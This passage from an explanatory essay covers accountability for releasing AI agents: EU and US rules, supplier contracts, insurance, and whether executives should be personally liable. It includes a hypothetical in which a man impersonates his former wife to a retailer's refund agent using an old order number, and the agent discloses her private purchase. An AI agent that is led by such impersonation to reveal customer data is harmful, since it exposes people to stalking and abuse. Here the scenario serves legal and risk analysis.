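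It is usually safer for the team to write down the risk together with the reason for accepting it, and to check that the reason would still sound decent if the injured customer read it. A lawyer might conclude that the team should write less down, but Brandt and the outside tester could still testify about what they had told Tully, and the retailer would have no record of the precautions it took.

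### European rules on release

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act (current text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page) requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk until what remains "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Providers must test before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined beforehand. Article 9 sets no maximum risk, so the provider first judges what is acceptable, and a regulator may later challenge that judgement. Article 17 (reproduced by activeMind.legal) also requires "an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of the management and other staff".

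These duties do not apply yet because an amending law postponed them. That law took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay.

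The refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the main duty under the Act is to tell customers that they are dealing with AI. This could change if the retailer gave the agent other work. A deployer takes on a provider's duties if, for example, it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or adapts an ordinary system to a high-risk purpose, according to the European Commission's *Article 25* page. In June, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported that the EU's AI Office was still drafting guidance on substantial modification.

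Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, and the EU has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Many developers rely on the Code of Practice, whose Commitment 4 covers risk acceptance. Under Commitment 8, a signatory must assign responsibility for overseeing the most serious risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and independently checking that it is adequate. It must also give the people responsible enough resources and let staff raise concerns without fear of retaliation. A committee can do the overseeing, so the Code doesn't guarantee that one person answers for a release.

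Signing the Code does not prove compliance. According to the European Parliament's timeline, only harmonised standards, the technical standards the EU formally recognises for this purpose, create a legal presumption that a company has met its obligations.

The new EU Product Liability Directive will matter more to many deployers. It covers products put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A court can presume the defect or the causal link if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A company that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so the retailer would count as one.

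But the Directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of personal data files. A privacy breach or a lost refund is not enough by itself for a claim.

### State laws, voluntary promises and bills in the United States

Three states have passed laws on the developers of the most capable models. None would apply to the retailer, and all address disasters rather than incorrect refunds.

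| Law | Main duties of large developers | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |

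*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that New York has opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and that the fine for a first violation can be up to $1 million. That is only 0.2% of the smallest covered company's revenue. The audit required by Illinois may have more effect on a release, because an outside auditor will check whether the developer followed its own procedure. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) calls it the first state audit requirement of this kind.

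California's SB 53 protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An employer may not punish them for telling the authorities, or a manager with power to act, about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern. An engineer on another team might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law could still protect her if she reported a legal violation.

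*What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, November 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and no statute sets a penalty for missing either date.

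A voluntary promise can still have legal effects if a company lies about keeping it. Holland & Knight (2026) describes a "dual approach" at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The agency has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies that deceive consumers about them. A developer that advertised an outside audit that never took place could face an FTC case if the agency chose to bring one.

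Congress has not passed a comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three proposals. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. A release reviewer can treat all three as signs of possible future law, but they impose no duties today.

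### When an official has agreed to the release

The US government already influences releases without such a law. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking certain AI companies to voluntarily submit new models for review before releasing them. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. OpenAI said it had told the government who was taking part, and that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

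McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, cites a report in which officials have a larger role. According to that report, Altman informed OpenAI's employees that officials would decide on each customer's access individually. This matters for accountability because an official who approves each customer has judged whether that customer should have the model, which an official who only receives a list of customers may not have done.

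OpenAI would remain responsible under either account. The order was voluntary and gave no company immunity, and a court could ask what the officials had examined. A review of cyber attacks, for instance, would provide little evidence about a model's medical advice. OpenAI could offer the review as evidence of care, but it would be weak evidence if the company had withheld a bad test result.

An injured person would find it hard to make the government pay. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), people sued over aircraft that US officials had certified without checking every part. The Supreme Court held that the government was immune because deciding how thoroughly to check manufacturers' work was a policy choice. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held that federal approval of a medical device could protect its manufacturer from many state-law claims. That protection came from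 a statute, and nothing equivalent covers the voluntary review of AI models.

If Congress combined these two protections in a licensing law for AI, a person harmed by an approved model might have nobody to sue. According to Transformer, none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so they appear to avoid the worst version of this problem. The company and the government should still record which version the officials saw, what they tested, and whether they gave an opinion or an approval. The record should also name the officials, and the company's decision-maker should sign separately.

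### How contracts move the cost

A contract between the retailer and its model supplier determines which of them finally bears a loss, but it can't stop a customer from suing the retailer, because the customer didn't sign the contract.

The supplier will usually want a cap on what it has to pay. Goryachev (2026), in *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?*, cites an insurance industry report for the claim that standard contracts limit damages to 12 months of fees. If the retailer pays $15,000 a month, that cap is $180,000. If a fault in the model exposed 1,000 customers' orders, at a loss of $2,000 each, the retailer would have to cover at least $1.82 million of the $2 million loss.

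The retailer can ask for a higher cap on the supplier's liability for data leaks, or for an indemnity, which is a promise to reimburse its losses from stated causes. The supplier can fairly object that it cannot see which tools and records each customer connects to its model, so a full indemnity would make it insure other companies' mistakes. A reasonable division is for the supplier to cover losses from faults it knew about and did not disclose and from changes it made to the model without notice, and for the retailer to cover losses from the permissions and instructions it chose.

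Article 25 of the AI Act provides a model for the disclosure clause. When a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, the original provider must tell the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it technical access for testing. The original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. Although the article's duty covers only high-risk systems, a retailer can ask for the same information in any contract.

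Insurance may not cover claims arising from the agent's actions. Verisk, which writes standard US insurance forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The finance director should read the policy before relying on it, especially if the risk register lists insurance as a safeguard.

### One wrongful disclosure

Suppose the refund agent is serving all fluent customers in March 2027. A man writes to it in his former wife's name and gives an order number from an old parcel. The agent confirms that she bought a book about leaving a violent marriage. When she finds out, she spends $2,000 on new locks and a week in a hotel.

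Her clearest claim is against the retailer, because it chose how the agent checks identity and the agent acted in its name. If she lives in the European Union, the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) lets her claim compensation for both the expense and the distress. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that the organisation must prove its precautions were appropriate, although a leak alone does not prove poor security. The retailer would also have to report the breach to the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to her was high, the retailer would have to tell her promptly.

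The approval would help both sides. The retailer could show that it had hidden her address, tested 300 attacks and rehearsed a shutdown. She could point to Strand's objection that purchases other than health products may be private too, which shows that the retailer had foreseen this kind of harm. The case would therefore probably depend on how good Tully's written answer was. If no tester had pretended to be another customer, the retailer would struggle to explain why.

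In the United States, the result would depend more on the state and on whether she could prove negligence. California's AB 316 would prevent the retailer from blaming the agent, but she would still have to prove her case. In Europe, the new Product Liability Directive would help her only if she had suffered a covered harm, such as a medically recognised psychological injury.

She could also sue her former husband for the deception. Her claim against the model supplier looks weak, because an order number was poor proof of identity with any model. If the supplier had changed the model without notice and the new version skipped the retailer's identity check, the retailer might recover its loss from the supplier, up to the cap.

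Tully would have to explain her decision to the chief executive and perhaps in court. She would probably not be personally liable to the customer, because she accepted a stated risk, answered the objection and hid nothing.

### Should executives be personally liable?

Some people would find that result too lenient on Tully. If the retailer paid a $1 million fine and she owned 0.1% of its shares, she would lose about $1,000. Other shareholders, who had no part in the decision, would bear most of the cost. A personal penalty would fall on Tully, the one person who could have refused the release.

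In some fields, US law already allows individuals to be held responsible for a company's failures. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse, although he had delegated the cleaning. The FTC (2026) told Congress that its 175 cases over unwanted calls had named 449 individuals as well as 575 companies. In 2023 it also put James Cory Rellas, the chief executive of the alcohol delivery company Drizly, under a personal order after a breach exposed data about 2.5 million people. He has to set up a security programme at any future company he runs that holds data on more than 25,000 people.

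German courts can also penalize managers, though less directly than some reports suggest. The Hamm court ruled against the two doctors' company over their chatbot, although DLA Piper writes that the court held the doctors themselves responsible. The doctors face detention of up to six months only if the company culpably breaks the court's order.

The argument against personal liability is that careful decisions can turn out badly. Tully relies on Brandt's tests and on a model she cannot inspect, and after a leak the risk will look more obvious than it did before. If she faced ruin every time a risk she accepted led to harm, she might refuse to release an agent that makes fewer mistakes than staff. Good candidates might turn her job down, and the company could give the job of approving releases to someone with less to lose and less power to say no. Staff might also stop putting warnings in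 writing.

Insurance also weakens the deterrent. In 2021, Boeing's directors settled a shareholder lawsuit over their supervision of the 737 MAX for $237.5 million, and their insurers paid. British banks have reported favourably on the rules that hold named individuals at their firms responsible, but these reports cannot show whether the threat of a penalty improves decisions or only makes them more defensive.

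The disagreement narrows once we separate concealment from error. A jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, in 2022 for hiding a data breach from the FTC, and few executives could claim they were unable to avoid that offence. The same reasoning would justify personal liability for an executive who deleted an objection, lied to a reviewer or restarted an agent knowing that it had triggered a stop rule. The case for liability is much weaker when an executive recorded a risk honestly, had good reasons to accept it, and was unlucky.
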